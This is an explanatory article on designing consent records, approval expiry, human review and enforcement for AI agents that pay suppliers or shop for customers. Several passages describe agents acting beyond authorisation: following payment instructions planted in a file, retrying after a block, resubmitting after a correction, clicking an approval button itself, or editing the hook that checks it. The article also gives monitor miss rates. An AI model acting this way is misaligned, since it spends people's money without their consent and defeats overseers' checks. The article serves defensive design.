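CoW Swap argues against a hard block because people sometimes have good reason to accept a terrible price, for example to get out of a token that is collapsing. That is reasonable for someone trading their own money. A firm whose agent pays suppliers will rarely be in that position, and when it is, someone other than the agent can approve the trade. If the firm relies on a setting like Aave Shield, it has to make sure the agent can't change it.

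## Did the customer agree to this, and recently enough?

A payment can be the right size, fit within the daily limit and go out at a fair rate without anyone having agreed to it. The euro invoice needs the manager's agreement, which was given 26 hours ago. A refund or a booking change usually needs the customer's.

### Identity, permission and agreement

People use the word "consent" for three different things.

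- Proof of identity shows who is there. When the manager logs in with a password and a code from a phone, the system can be fairly sure that this is the manager. The login doesn't show that the manager wants to pay anyone.
- A standing permission lets the agent act within limits without asking each time. The manager might allow it to pay this supplier's invoices up to 6,000 dollars each, without having seen the invoice for 4,800 euros.
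- Agreement to a particular action means that the manager has looked at this invoice and approved its payment. It doesn't extend to the next invoice, even if the amount is the same.

Proof of identity is easy to mistake for consent. If a manager logs in at 09:00 and the software counts that login as approval for every payment the agent makes that day, the login proves who the manager is, but the manager has not agreed to any of the payments. A standing permission is enough for small, routine purchases, since an agent that asked about each one would save little work. For larger or unusual payments, the firm should require agreement to the particular payment.

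### The consent record

A policy can't check an agreement that exists only in the manager's memory, so the firm stores a consent record. This is the record for the euro invoice, with the tests that the policy runs when the agent proposes the payment:

| Field | What the record contains | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The manager, who had logged in | Can this person approve the supplier's invoices? | Pass |
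| Agent | The firm's payment agent | Is this the agent proposing the payment? | Pass |
| Payee | The supplier, as listed in the firm's records | Does the account number belong to this supplier? | Pass |
| Purpose | The invoice number | Does the payment settle this invoice? | Pass |
| Amount | Up to 4,800 euros | Is the payment within this amount? | Pass |
| Withdrawal | None | Is the approval still in force? | Pass |
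| Uses left | One | Is there at least one left? | Pass |
| Time of approval | 26 hours ago | Was it at most 24 hours ago? | Fail |

The check is a conjunction, meaning that every part has to be true. If *t* is the time of approval and *T* is the longest time that an approval lasts, consent is valid when

right person and agent, and payee matches, and purpose matches, and amount ≤ limit, and not withdrawn, and uses left ≥ 1, and now − *t* ≤ *T*

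The manager's approval is 26 hours old and the limit is 24, so the policy holds the payment and the agent must ask the manager again. The manager may well approve it within seconds because nothing has changed, but the software cannot predict that.

Sakhuja, in *When AI starts spending, India needs a new grammar of consent*, proposes a similar list for consumers whose agents shop for them. It covers purpose, value, time, permitted merchants or categories, and withdrawal, plus a record of what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and why it paid. As an example of a purpose limit, Sakhuja says permission to buy groceries shouldn't let an agent buy electronics just because the same platform sells both.

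Purpose is the hardest field to test. Software can compare two invoice numbers, but it can't easily check whether a purchase fits an instruction such as "restock the kitchen from the cheapest reliable seller". A firm can turn part of that instruction into lists of approved sellers and product categories. The agent still has to judge the rest, such as whether the kitchen needs more coffee.

When a payment involves a currency exchange, the amount field in the record should state what the firm owes, which is in euros for this invoice, with a maximum cost in dollars if the manager wants one. The policy has already denied the quote of 1.1110, so the agent has to find another. If the manager had approved exactly 5,332.80 dollars, a better quote of 1.1055 would reduce the cost to 5,306.40 dollars and the payment would no longer match the approval.

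### How long an approval should last

Circumstances change after an approval. A manager may approve an invoice the day before the warehouse reports that half the order is missing. People also forget standing permissions. An instruction from March to reorder printer supplies may still be running in November, after the firm has switched suppliers.

The right *T* depends on how much the firm could lose. Suppose that asking the manager again costs *c* in staff time and the payment is worth *A*. Each day there is a probability *p* that something happens which would make the manager refuse. If the approval is *t* days old, paying without asking has an expected cost of about *p* × *t* × *A*. Asking again is worthwhile once this exceeds *c*, so

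*T* = *c* ÷ (*p* × *A*)

If a review costs 15 dollars, as in the earlier example of choosing a cap, and the probability is 0.3% a day, *T* is 5,000 ÷ *A* days.

| Payment in dollars | Longest time before asking again |
|---|---|
| 50 | 100 days |
| 500 | 10 days |
| 5,332.80 (the euro invoice) | 22.5 hours |
| 50,000 | 2.4 hours |

The firm's 24-hour limit is about right for the euro invoice under these assumptions. The firm can estimate *p* by counting how often managers cancel invoices between approval and payment. The formula assumes that a wrong payment is lost completely, so *T* can be longer for a supplier that reliably returns overpayments. *T* should be shorter for payments that nobody can reverse, such as most crypto transfers.

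A limit in hours also has to fit the working week. If the manager approves an invoice at 16:00 on Friday and the agent pays invoices at 09:00 on Monday, the approval is 65 hours old, so under a 24-hour limit every invoice approved on a Friday afternoon would need a second approval. The firm could pay on Friday evenings or count only working hours, although an invoice can still go out of date over a weekend.

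The policy should measure the approval's age when the payment goes out, not when the agent first proposes it. With a 24-hour limit, an approval that is 23 hours old at the first check will have expired if the payment then waits two hours.

Someone who takes over a computer where the manager is logged in can approve invoices as the manager. A 24-hour limit on approvals doesn't prevent this, because the approvals will be only seconds old. The firm also needs to limit the age of the login, probably to minutes for large payments.

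### Evidence of consent

An agent may report that the manager approved a payment when the manager did not. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes software that turns a written policy into rules and checks each tool call against them. Like the system of Kang and colleagues, it accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, not from the agent's claims.

A test case in *NOMOS* shows why the source of an instruction matters more than its wording. A user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The file also contains a message, supposedly from the user, telling the agent to send money to another account first. The agent follows the message and proposes a payment of 50 dollars. The software blocks the payment because the message came from the file rather than the user's side of the conversation, and the account appears in neither the user's own messages nor the payment history.

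The same rule blocks the legitimate bill, because the user agreed to pay it but never gave the payee's account number, which also appears only in the file. A firm can avoid this problem for its regular suppliers by looking up their account numbers in its own records.

A genuine tool result can still contain a false claim of consent. If the agent searches the mailbox and finds an email that reads "approved, please pay", anyone could have written that email. For the euro invoice, the result should come from the system where the manager approves invoices, and the agent must not be able to write to that system.

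Payment history has a similar weakness. The banking policy in *NOMOS* allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could get into that history by sending the account a small, unsolicited payment. They suggest limiting such rules by the direction or age of the earlier transaction, or requiring explicit confirmation. A firm that treats past payments as a sign of approval should count only outgoing payments that a person approved.

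Even the user's own words can be poor evidence of consent if the check doesn't compare them with the action. In another *NOMOS* test, a user asked for an email, and planted text contained an instruction to create a calendar entry about a hotel booking. The written policy allowed only entries that the user had requested, but the rule made from it checked only whether the user had asked for any change. The email request passed that check, so the agent created the entry. In a payment policy, the payee, purpose and amount fields prevent this kind of mistake.

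A "yes" also covers only what the manager was asked. An agent could ask the manager to approve 480 euros and then propose a payment of 4,800 euros. The software should therefore write the question itself, using the tool call that will run, and store the question with the answer. This doesn't ensure that the manager reads the question carefully.

The rule's wording determines whether a missing approval blocks the payment, as it does with missing prices. If the manager never saw the invoice, "block the payment if the manager has refused it" lets the payment through, but "block the payment until the manager has approved it" stops it. Yu and colleagues prefer the "until" form for rules about confirmation.

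### One confirmation for one attempt

In *NOMOS*, even a failed attempt uses up the user's confirmation. In one airline test, a customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's first call failed because of a data format error. The agent tried again without telling the customer, and the software blocked the second call. The agent then apologised and transferred the customer to a human agent, although a second "yes" from the customer would have satisfied the rule.

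Yu and colleagues defend the rule on security grounds, because an agent that retries on its own can change the call a little each time until it is far from what the user approved. The drawback is clear in the airline case, where the customer had agreed to the booking, hadn't received it and still wanted it.

A firm can reduce that burden by separating two kinds of retry. If the connection fails and the surrounding software resends the same request with the same idempotency key, nobody has made a new decision and the provider won't pay twice, so one confirmation can cover both requests. If the language model writes a new tool call, the firm should ask the customer again, because the model may have changed something.

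The software has to mark the confirmation as used before it sends the payment. Otherwise two calls made at the same moment could both use it, the same problem as with running totals. If the software crashes between marking the confirmation and sending the payment, the firm only has to ask the manager again.

Kang and colleagues handle repeated calls less strictly. Their software removes the first unauthorised call and tells the agent what is missing, but then stops blocking calls until the user's next message. This avoids interrupting the agent repeatedly, but an agent that ignores the correction and immediately repeats the call can get it through, so the design is too weak for payments.

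A manager who selects 40 invoices and clicks "approve" once has given one confirmation for 40 payments, and a strict reading of the single-use rule would allow only the first. The firm can instead store a separate approval record for each selected invoice and let the agent use each record once.

### Withdrawal while a payment is under way

Suppose the manager withdraws approval one second after the policy checks it, and the payment goes out one second later. The check was correct when it ran, but the firm has made a payment that the manager no longer approved. To prevent this, the software should read the approval again and mark it as used in one uninterrupted step just before it sends the payment.

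The outcome then depends on when the withdrawal arrives:

| When the manager withdraws | What the software does | What it tells the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Before it marks the approval as used | Refuses the payment | The payment will not go out |
| After that, but before it contacts the bank | Stops the payment if it still can | Whether it stopped the payment |
| After the bank has received the request | Asks the bank to cancel or return the payment | The payment has left and may not come back |

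The last column matters because people act on what they think has happened. Sakhuja gives the example of an agent that buys something after the user believes the permission has ended. A screen that shows "permission withdrawn" while a payment is still on its way to the bank would create that belief.

Withdrawing a standing permission should also stop any payments the agent has queued under it. This is difficult when several services hold copies of the permission, because withdrawing one copy leaves the others active. Sakhuja argues that users should be able to withdraw permission everywhere from a single place.

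A planned EU law would partly address this. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), banks would have to give customers a dashboard for viewing and withdrawing the permissions they have given other firms to use their accounts through open banking. The European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and most of the law would apply only from late 2028 or 2029.

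### Fresh logins with OAuth

OAuth is a standard that lets a program use an online service on someone's behalf. The program presents a token, a digital pass that the person obtained by logging in. The service will normally accept the token until it expires, even if the person logged in some time ago and is no longer at the computer.

Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, define a way for a service to demand a newer or stronger login. The exchange works as follows:

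1. The agent sends a request with its token.
2. The service decides that the login behind the token is too old or too weak. It refuses the request and states what it requires, using `max_age` for the maximum age in seconds and `acr_values` for the acceptable kinds of login.
3. The agent's program sends the person to the login page, where the person logs in again.
4. The login system issues a new token that contains the time and type of the login.
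5. The agent repeats its request with the new token, and the service accepts it.

Bertocci and Campbell give a sample token that expires about 47 minutes after the login. If a payment service set `max_age` to 300 seconds, it would refuse this token five minutes after the login, while other services could keep accepting it for more than 40 minutes longer. Renewing a token doesn't change the recorded login time, so an agent can't make an old login look new. The service can also require a stronger login when more is at stake, such as for purchases above a certain price.

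But the scheme proves only identity. The sample token has the permission "purchase", with no payee or amount, so an agent could use a fresh token for a different purchase from the one that prompted the login.

### The EU rule on amount and payee

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) comes much closer to requiring agreement to one specific action. When a customer pays online, the bank must normally confirm their identity with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, something they have and something they are, such as a fingerprint. This produces the code described earlier, which the bank can accept only once and which becomes invalid if the amount or payee changes. The bank must also protect the payment details it shows the customer from tampering.

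For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees, but the rule doesn't mention the individual amounts. If a batch pays one supplier 5,000 euros and another 1,000, someone could swap the two amounts without changing the total or the payees. A firm's own record should therefore list each payee's amount.

The regulation doesn't set a lifetime for the code, but it requires that customers be logged out after at most five minutes of inactivity. This protects someone who walks away from a computer, but an attacker who has taken over the session can keep it open by clicking. OAuth's `max_age` is stricter because it counts from the last login, and activity doesn't extend it.

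Several exemptions allow a bank to skip the two-part check, and each one turns agreement to a payment into something more like a standing permission:

- The customer can put a payee on a list of trusted beneficiaries. The article that creates this exemption sets no maximum amount and no expiry date.
- After the customer has approved the first payment in a series, later payments of the same amount to the same payee can go through.
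- Payments of up to 30 euros can go through until the total since the last check passes 100 euros or the number of payments passes five, depending on which limit the bank applies.
- Firms can use special payment systems that aren't open to consumers, if the authorities are satisfied that these are at least as secure.

If the firm in the example has listed its supplier as a trusted beneficiary, the bank may pay the invoice without asking anyone. The firm therefore can't rely on the bank's check to enforce its own 24-hour limit.

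It is also unclear how an agent should pass the check. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the EU and UK rules assume a person who enters a PIN, scans a fingerprint or responds to a notification. Freshfields suggests giving the agent a token, limited in time and scope, which shows that the user has already passed the check. No current rule explicitly covers this approach, so firms may need to ask their regulators.

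### Variable recurring payments in the UK

Britain kept the rule on amount and payee after leaving the EU, in the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*. British banks also support variable recurring payments, a form of standing permission. The customer passes the bank's check once and agrees to a payee, a maximum for each payment and a maximum for each period, such as a month. A payment firm can then vary the amount and timing of payments within those limits until the permission expires or the customer withdraws it.

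This suits an agent better than the EU exemption for a fixed series, because bills vary. The limits work like the per-action cap and the running total in a firm's own policy. They don't restrict what each payment is for, so an agent could pay the right supplier for an order that nobody placed.

### India's recurring payments and its plan for agents

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a national instant-payment network, handled more than 24.5 billion transactions in August 2026, according to Sakhuja. People in India can already authorise recurring payments, such as a streaming subscription, for a defined merchant, amount or schedule, but this leaves an agent almost nothing to decide.

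The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, has been preparing a looser arrangement called the Unified Agent Protocol. Apetrei (2026), in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, relays a Reuters report that the protocol would build on two existing tools. UPI Circle lets an account holder delegate payments to someone else, possibly an agent. Reserve Pay lets a customer set money aside for several later payments. Banks currently cap the reserved sum at about $105 and the period at 90 days, though both limits could change for agents.

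Reserving money simplifies the "uses left" field, because the permission is used up when the reserved sum is gone. It also limits the loss from a mistake to that sum.

The New Indian Express' *AI agents move closer to UPI payments as India builds authorisation framework* reports that agents would start with small, frequent purchases such as groceries, within rules and limits the user sets. An agent might later buy a product once its price falls below a chosen level. NPCI would also keep a register of approved agents.

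Kawale (2026), in *India may allow agentic AI-led UPI transactions under new NPCI protocol*, cites people familiar with the plan who say that NPCI would verify the agent and log its transactions but wouldn't see what the agent bought. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means that NPCI couldn't enforce Sakhuja's rule against using a grocery permission for electronics, so the merchant or the payment app would have to.

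None of this is in operation yet. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (September 2026) reported that NPCI had paused the plan while it worked on user protection and the risks of agents that go wrong. People familiar with the plan had told Kawale in July that it would probably need approval from India's central bank.

### Signed mandates in AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, stores consent in mandates, digitally signed records that reveal any later change. The first version covered card payments that a user approved in person. The current design also lets an agent buy things while the user is away.

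AP2 uses two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and a Payment Mandate covers how it pays. Either can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before anyone knows the exact purchase, while a closed mandate authorises one finished order or one specific amount.

When the user is present, they see the final order and approve it and the payment directly. When the user is away, the process has more steps:

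1. The user signs open mandates that contain the limits.
2. The agent finds something to buy, and the merchant signs the final order.
3. The agent chooses an open mandate whose limits fit the order.
4. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate with its own key. A hash, a short code calculated from the order, links the two.
5. The payment processor accepts or rejects the payment and returns a signed receipt.

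A guide to AP2 from the company Eco lists the limits a user can set. For the order, the user can restrict the merchants and items. For the payment, they can set a budget, an amount range, permitted payees and payment methods, a range of dates, and rules on repeat purchases. Open mandates also contain the agent's public key, which ties them to one agent. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that still gives the agent time to finish its task.

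Whoever checks the payment receives a closed mandate whether or not the user was present, but it is evidence that the user agreed to this order only if they were. If the user was away, the agent signed the closed mandate, so it shows only what the agent decided. Under the rule that an agent's claims don't count as consent, the checker then has to rely on the open mandate, which the user signed, and compare the purchase with the limits in it.

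AP2 leaves the choice between open mandates to the agent's developer. When a user has signed one mandate for office supplies and another for travel, the agent may charge a suitcase to the office supplies mandate if that mandate's limits are loose enough.

To prevent double payments, AP2 says the agent must not create overlapping mandates until it receives a receipt showing an error. The agent can then apparently try again under the same open mandate without going back to the user. *NOMOS* would require a new confirmation. AP2's approach is reasonable as long as the failed attempt really moved no money, because the user agreed to a set of limits and not to one attempt.

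A signed mandate is harder to withdraw than an entry in a firm's database, because copies of it still carry a valid signature after the user withdraws consent. The withdrawal has to reach whoever checks the mandate, which is a good reason to set short expiry dates.

### What each scheme leaves to the agent

| Scheme | What is fixed | What expires | What the agent may still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
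| OAuth step-up | The person, and how they logged in | The login, after `max_age` seconds | Payee, amount and purpose, within the token's general permission |
| EU authentication code | Amount and payee | The code, after one use or any change to either | The reason for the payment |
| UK variable recurring payment | Payee, and maximums for each payment and period | The permission, on its end date or on withdrawal | Amount, timing and reason, within the maximums |
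| India, existing recurring payment | Merchant, amount or schedule | The authorisation, when the series ends or the customer cancels it | Almost nothing |
| India, planned agent payments | The registered agent and the user's limits, possibly with a reserved sum | Reserved sums currently last up to 90 days | Product, merchant and timing, within the limits |
| AP2, user present | The exact order and payment | The approval applies to that order only | Nothing after the approval |
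| AP2, user away | The agent and the limits in the open mandates | The open mandates, on their expiry dates | The order, the timing and which open mandate to use |

The EU code for the euro invoice would be tied to the supplier and the amount, but not to the invoice number. If the supplier bills 4,800 euros every month, an agent could use the approval for September's invoice to pay August's, which the manager had disputed. The firm therefore needs its own consent record even when the bank asks for a code.

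## When should the policy stop and ask a person?

The euro invoice takes the supplier over its daily limit, but the payment may still be correct. The manager may have ordered extra stock by phone and expected two bills at once. If nobody recorded that, the policy can't check it. Refusing the payment would then leave a genuine bill unpaid, but allowing payments over the limit without a check would make the limit pointless. Referring the payment lets someone who knows about the order decide.

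The agent may be missing an ordinary fact. In Tom's Guide's *Walmart now lets Meta Muse AI do your Black Friday shopping*, a reviewer asked Muse, Meta's AI agent, for a gift for a husband who does a lot of yard work. Muse showed a few items before buying anything. The husband already owned many of them, which checks on price and amount would not have caught.

Whether to allow, deny or refer depends on how likely the payment is to be wrong and how good the reviewer is. The expected costs are roughly:

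allow: *p* × *A*

deny: (1 − *p*) × *d*

refer: *c* + *p* × (1 − *h*) × *A*

Here *p* is the probability that the payment is wrong, *A* is its amount, *d* is the cost of refusing a correct payment, *c* is the cost of a review, and *h* is the share of wrong payments that the reviewer catches. The formulas assume that the firm recovers nothing from a wrong payment and that the reviewer approves every correct one.

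At the second quote of 1.1055, the invoice costs 5,306.40 dollars. Suppose 2% of payments over the daily limit are wrong, refusing a correct one costs 200 dollars in late fees and staff time, and a review costs 15 dollars, as before. The expected cost is then 106 dollars for allowing the payment and 196 dollars for denying it. Referring it to a reviewer has an expected cost of 15 dollars if they catch every mistake and 68 dollars if they catch half.

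If 95% of such payments were wrong, denying them would cost only 10 dollars each on average, less than the review costs. Denial is therefore better than review for actions that are almost never right.

### How many payments people can review

Suppose a firm sends 2,000 payments a day and a quick review takes two minutes. Referring 5% of the payments to a person means 100 reviews, which take 3 hours 20 minutes. Referring 30% means 600 reviews and 20 hours, or two and a half full-time jobs. If the reviewers still have only 3 hours 20 minutes, they can spend just 20 seconds on each payment.

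This workload depends heavily on the cap. If the payments have the same mix of sizes as in the earlier example, a cap of 3,000 dollars produces 360 referrals a day (12 hours of review), a cap of 6,000 produces 60 (2 hours) and a cap of 12,000 produces 12 (24 minutes). Other rules add to the total, and four rules that each refer 2% of payments can together refer up to 8%. The firm also has to plan for busy days. If 5,000 payments arrive at the end of the month and 5% are referred, the referrals would take 8 hours 20 minutes to review.

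Referring fewer actions to a person usually means missing more mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for this trade-off in coding. In auto mode, a second language model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions instead of the user. Its quick first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A slower second stage re-examined the flagged actions. With both stages, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the 52.

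For the firm with 2,000 payments a day, 8.5% would mean 170 unnecessary reviews, taking 5 hours 40 minutes, while 0.4% would mean 8 reviews, taking 16 minutes. A firm shouldn't expect the same miss rates for payments, because those rates come from only 52 cases, which involved coding commands.

Financial regulators are considering the same problem. The Financial Stability Board (2026), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, proposed 12 practices for financial institutions that use AI. The proposals, published on 10 June, cover human oversight and AI agents, according to XBRL International's *FSB consults on responsible AI adoption in finance* (2026).

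According to GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, the Board's report recognises that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions doesn't scale, and that effective monitoring may require another AI. GOLDAi argues that people are more effective when they design the rules and handle referrals. Its founder discloses a commercial interest in this approach, but the arithmetic above also supports it, since people can manage 60 referrals a day but can't carefully watch 2,000 payments.

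### Payments worth cents

Asking a person to approve payments above a threshold suits invoices because a mistake usually costs far more than a review. It doesn't suit an agent that makes 10,000 two-cent payments a day for data. Those payments total 200 dollars, and reviewing each for two minutes would take 333 hours. With a threshold of one dollar per payment, a person would review none of them, even if the agent got stuck in a loop and sent a million.

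When an agent makes many two-cent payments, a person should approve a budget for all of them together, such as 250 dollars a day, rather than approve each one. One decision then covers 12,500 payments, and the policy should refer the first payment that would exceed the budget to a person. The request should show how many payments the agent has made, who received the most and how the day compares with a normal one, because a single payment reveals very little.

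Approving a rule can also replace many separate reviews. GOLDAi describes a case study from the Board's report in which an agent proposes fraud-detection rules and a bank's analysts approve each one before the bank uses it.

### What approval rates show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post on auto mode reported 93%.

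A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only the dangerous ones approves 99.9% of requests, while a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests, which could include all the dangerous ones or none.

Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but it takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively. It notes that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. That comparison supports Anthropic's reading but doesn't prove it, because a user may reject a safe plan just to improve it.

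Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as requests accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits habituation, the tendency to respond less to a signal the more often it appears. Another possible explanation is that the testers who got through 50 requests were already the quickest to approve. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

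Other reasons for caution are that Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product, and that the testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Participants in the bank experiment by AlZomai and colleagues caught large changes far more often, perhaps because they were approving payments they had made themselves.

Still, a catch rate as low as 13.6% would make many referrals pointless. In the euro invoice calculation, referral would then cost 107 dollars, slightly more than letting the payment through unchecked.

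Adding a person after the automatic check wouldn't have helped much either. The check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of those, or about 5%. People might do better if they saw only the few cases the software flagged as doubtful, but the experiment didn't test this. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

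Frequent approval requests also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. In a payments team, a manager might similarly raise a supplier's limit to stop the requests. The person who answers the requests therefore shouldn't be able to change the rule that triggers them.

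A firm can test its own reviewers as in the experiment, by occasionally adding a payment that they should refuse and that the software won't send even if they approve it. If reviewers handle 100 referrals a day, one daily test takes about 1% of their time and produces about 250 results a year. If they catch nearly all the tests and still approve almost every real payment a rule refers to them, the rule is probably too strict. If they miss most of the tests, their approvals aren't evidence that the rule should be loosened.

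### What the reviewer needs to see

A request such as "The agent wants to pay a supplier. Approve?" gives the manager nothing to check. For the euro invoice, a more useful request would contain the following:

| Information | For the euro invoice | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exact payment | 4,800 euros to the supplier's account, costing 5,306.40 dollars | The tool call that will run |
| Reasons for the referral | The supplier's total would reach 10,306.40 dollars, against a limit of 10,000, and the approval is 26 hours old, against a limit of 24 | The policy's decision |
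| Earlier payments today | 5,000 dollars at 09:00, with its invoice number | The firm's ledger |
| Usual payments | A median of 5,000 dollars | The firm's ledger |
| What the payment is for | The invoice and the delivery record | The accounts system |
| Deadline | Refused if nobody answers by 17:00 | The firm's settings |

Two rules refer this payment to a person. If the manager has the authority to settle both questions, the software should ask once and show both reasons. It should leave out the checks that passed, so the manager, unlike the Citigroup trader, wouldn't have to search a long list.

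The manager can see from the reasons what to check. If the approval has expired, they only need to confirm that nothing has changed, but if the total has been exceeded, they should look at the morning's payment. The comparison with past payments helps them notice a wrong amount. A manager who handles many suppliers may not know whether 48,000 euros is normal for this one, but will probably stop to check a payment ten times the usual size.

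A consent request should take the payment details from the tool call, not from the agent's summary, because a persuasive summary could mislead the person. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what its classifier sees for a similar reason, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad action. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's instructions when its input included those messages and the results of tool calls.

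But removing the agent's explanation can make it harder to check where information came from. Anthropic's classifier, for example, can't tell whether the agent found a job's identifier in a search result or made it up. A manager may also wonder where an invoice came from. The request can include the agent's explanation below the facts, labelled as the agent's, with a link to the original document.

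A payment policy should hold each call for approval once its arguments are final, or require the full list of payments in advance. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* describes software that scans an agent's code for sensitive tools and pauses the run before the code executes. This is better than relying on the agent's description of its plan, but code can call `send_payment` in a loop or calculate the amount as it runs, so the reviewer may not know how many payments it will make or how large they will be.

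The manager should answer somewhere the agent can't reach. If the agent controls the manager's browser, it could click the "approve" button itself, perhaps following planted instructions. An email with an approval link has the same weakness if the agent can read the mailbox. An app on the manager's phone is safer, as long as the agent can't access the phone.

GOLDAi adds that the reviewer must have the authority to decide and must leave a record that others can examine. In its view, a person isn't an independent check if they approve reflexively, lack time or context, or can't identify the rule that applies.

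### When nobody answers

If nobody answers by the deadline, the policy should refuse the payment and release any amount it has reserved. The agent can propose an ordinary invoice again the next morning. If a delay would be expensive, the firm should name a deputy who can answer when the manager is away.

The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* normally waits for explicit approval, but its operators can configure it to approve automatically. This setting is riskier, because a firm that used it for payments would no longer refer them to a person.

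An agent could also keep sending requests until a tired manager says yes. Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If it can't ask the user, it ends the run. A payment policy could similarly suspend an agent after a few refusals and treat a manager's "no" as final for that invoice until a person reopens it.

### The choices the reviewer never sees

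Even an accurate approval request shows only the action the agent chose. A manager may approve a purchase that looks fair without knowing that the agent overlooked a cheaper supplier.

For example, when Muse shops at the US retailer Walmart, it chooses from the products that Walmart sends back, and the shopper may never see the rest of the list. Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* notes that Walmart hasn't disclosed how it ranks products for agents or whether any of those products are paid placements.

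The order of that list can affect the agent's choice. In the article's own test, nine AI models shopped from the same six sets of products, which included an obviously fake deal. They bought the fake deal 65% of the time when it was listed first and 34% of the time when it was listed anywhere else. Muse wasn't among the models, and the test didn't include people, who may be just as easily swayed.

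This objection is strongest when the agent has many options. For the euro invoice, the software can get the supplier and the amount from the firm's own records. The agent chooses the exchange rate provider, but the limit of 50 basis points against an independent rate caps the cost of a poor choice. For open-ended purchases, the software should record every option the agent received, so that the reviewer can look at the ones the agent rejected. Checking them all would take far longer than two minutes, so the firm could do this for a sample of purchases.

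### Letting customers choose the threshold

Customers can also set their own threshold for approval. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduces Agent Profiles, which give each AI assistant a separate profile in the customer's account. According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, customers can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy on its own up to a limit, such as 50, 100 or 200 dollars. Walmart compares this to adding an authorised user to a credit card.

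Neither The Straits Times nor Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta's Muse shop its shelves* specifies whether the limit applies to each order or to a running total. If it applies to each order, an agent with a $100 limit could place ten $90 orders without asking.

Muse began shopping at Walmart through these profiles in late November 2026. Customers set the limit when they add their first product. Their purchase history shows which orders the agent placed, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026). The service is still an invitation-only test, according to etailment's *Walmart* (2026).

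The rules also depend on how the agent connects to the shop. etailment reports that Walmart requires a person to approve every purchase by an agent that doesn't use Agent Gateway, Walmart's connection for agents. Through the gateway, the agent can check out on its own within the customer's limits but can't add or change a payment method. Walmart can still ask for an extra approval, so staying within those limits doesn't guarantee that a purchase will go through.

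Tom's Guide says shoppers still have to approve the purchase, which seems to contradict this. The reviewer may have chosen to approve every purchase, or Muse may ask for confirmation even when Walmart doesn't require it. Claude Duet, an agent Anthropic released as a preview in October, also makes online purchases with the user's approval.

Many consumers seem to want something between approving each purchase and setting a limit in advance. In a survey reported by Talk Business & Politics, more than half of respondents wanted real-time notifications of spending with a "veto window" in which they could stop a purchase. A veto window reverses the rule for unanswered requests, because the purchase goes ahead if the customer doesn't respond. That is reasonable for a blender from Walmart, because Walmart's normal returns policy also covers purchases made through Muse. It would be a poor way to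 approve a bank transfer that the firm may never get back.

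## Where must the check run so that the agent cannot skip it?

A firm could write its cap into the agent's instructions: "Never pay more than 6,000 dollars without approval." The agent will usually comply, but nothing forces it to. A misread amount or a planted message can still lead it to propose a payment of 48,000 dollars, which will go through if no other limit applies. A control therefore has to be able to stop the payment even after the agent has proposed it.

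AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as untrusted. A limit in the software that carries out the tool calls applies whatever the model was told. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested how far models protect themselves, using eight scenarios based on real attacks on agents. Of the models that completed all eight, one refused in every scenario, two refused in only three each, and the most expensive refused in four. Instructions are still worth writing, because an agent that knows the cap will propose fewer payments that break it.

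An agent can skip a check that runs outside the model if it has another way to make the payment. To pay the euro invoice, it could call `send_payment`, run a script that contacts the bank with a password it found in a file, or log in to the bank's website. A check on `send_payment` covers only the first route.

### A hook in the agent framework

A hook, like those in Claude Code, runs inside the framework, which is the program that carries out the model's tool calls. It is the best place to check a payment's purpose because it can read the tool call alongside the user's request and the invoice.

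The hook has no record of payments by other agents or by staff unless it can read a shared ledger. If the agent runs a script that sends 40 payments, the hook may receive only the command that starts the script.

The firm has to trust the framework to call the hook every time, and trust the computer that runs both. An agent that can edit files on that computer may be able to edit or delete the hook.

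### A gateway in front of the tools

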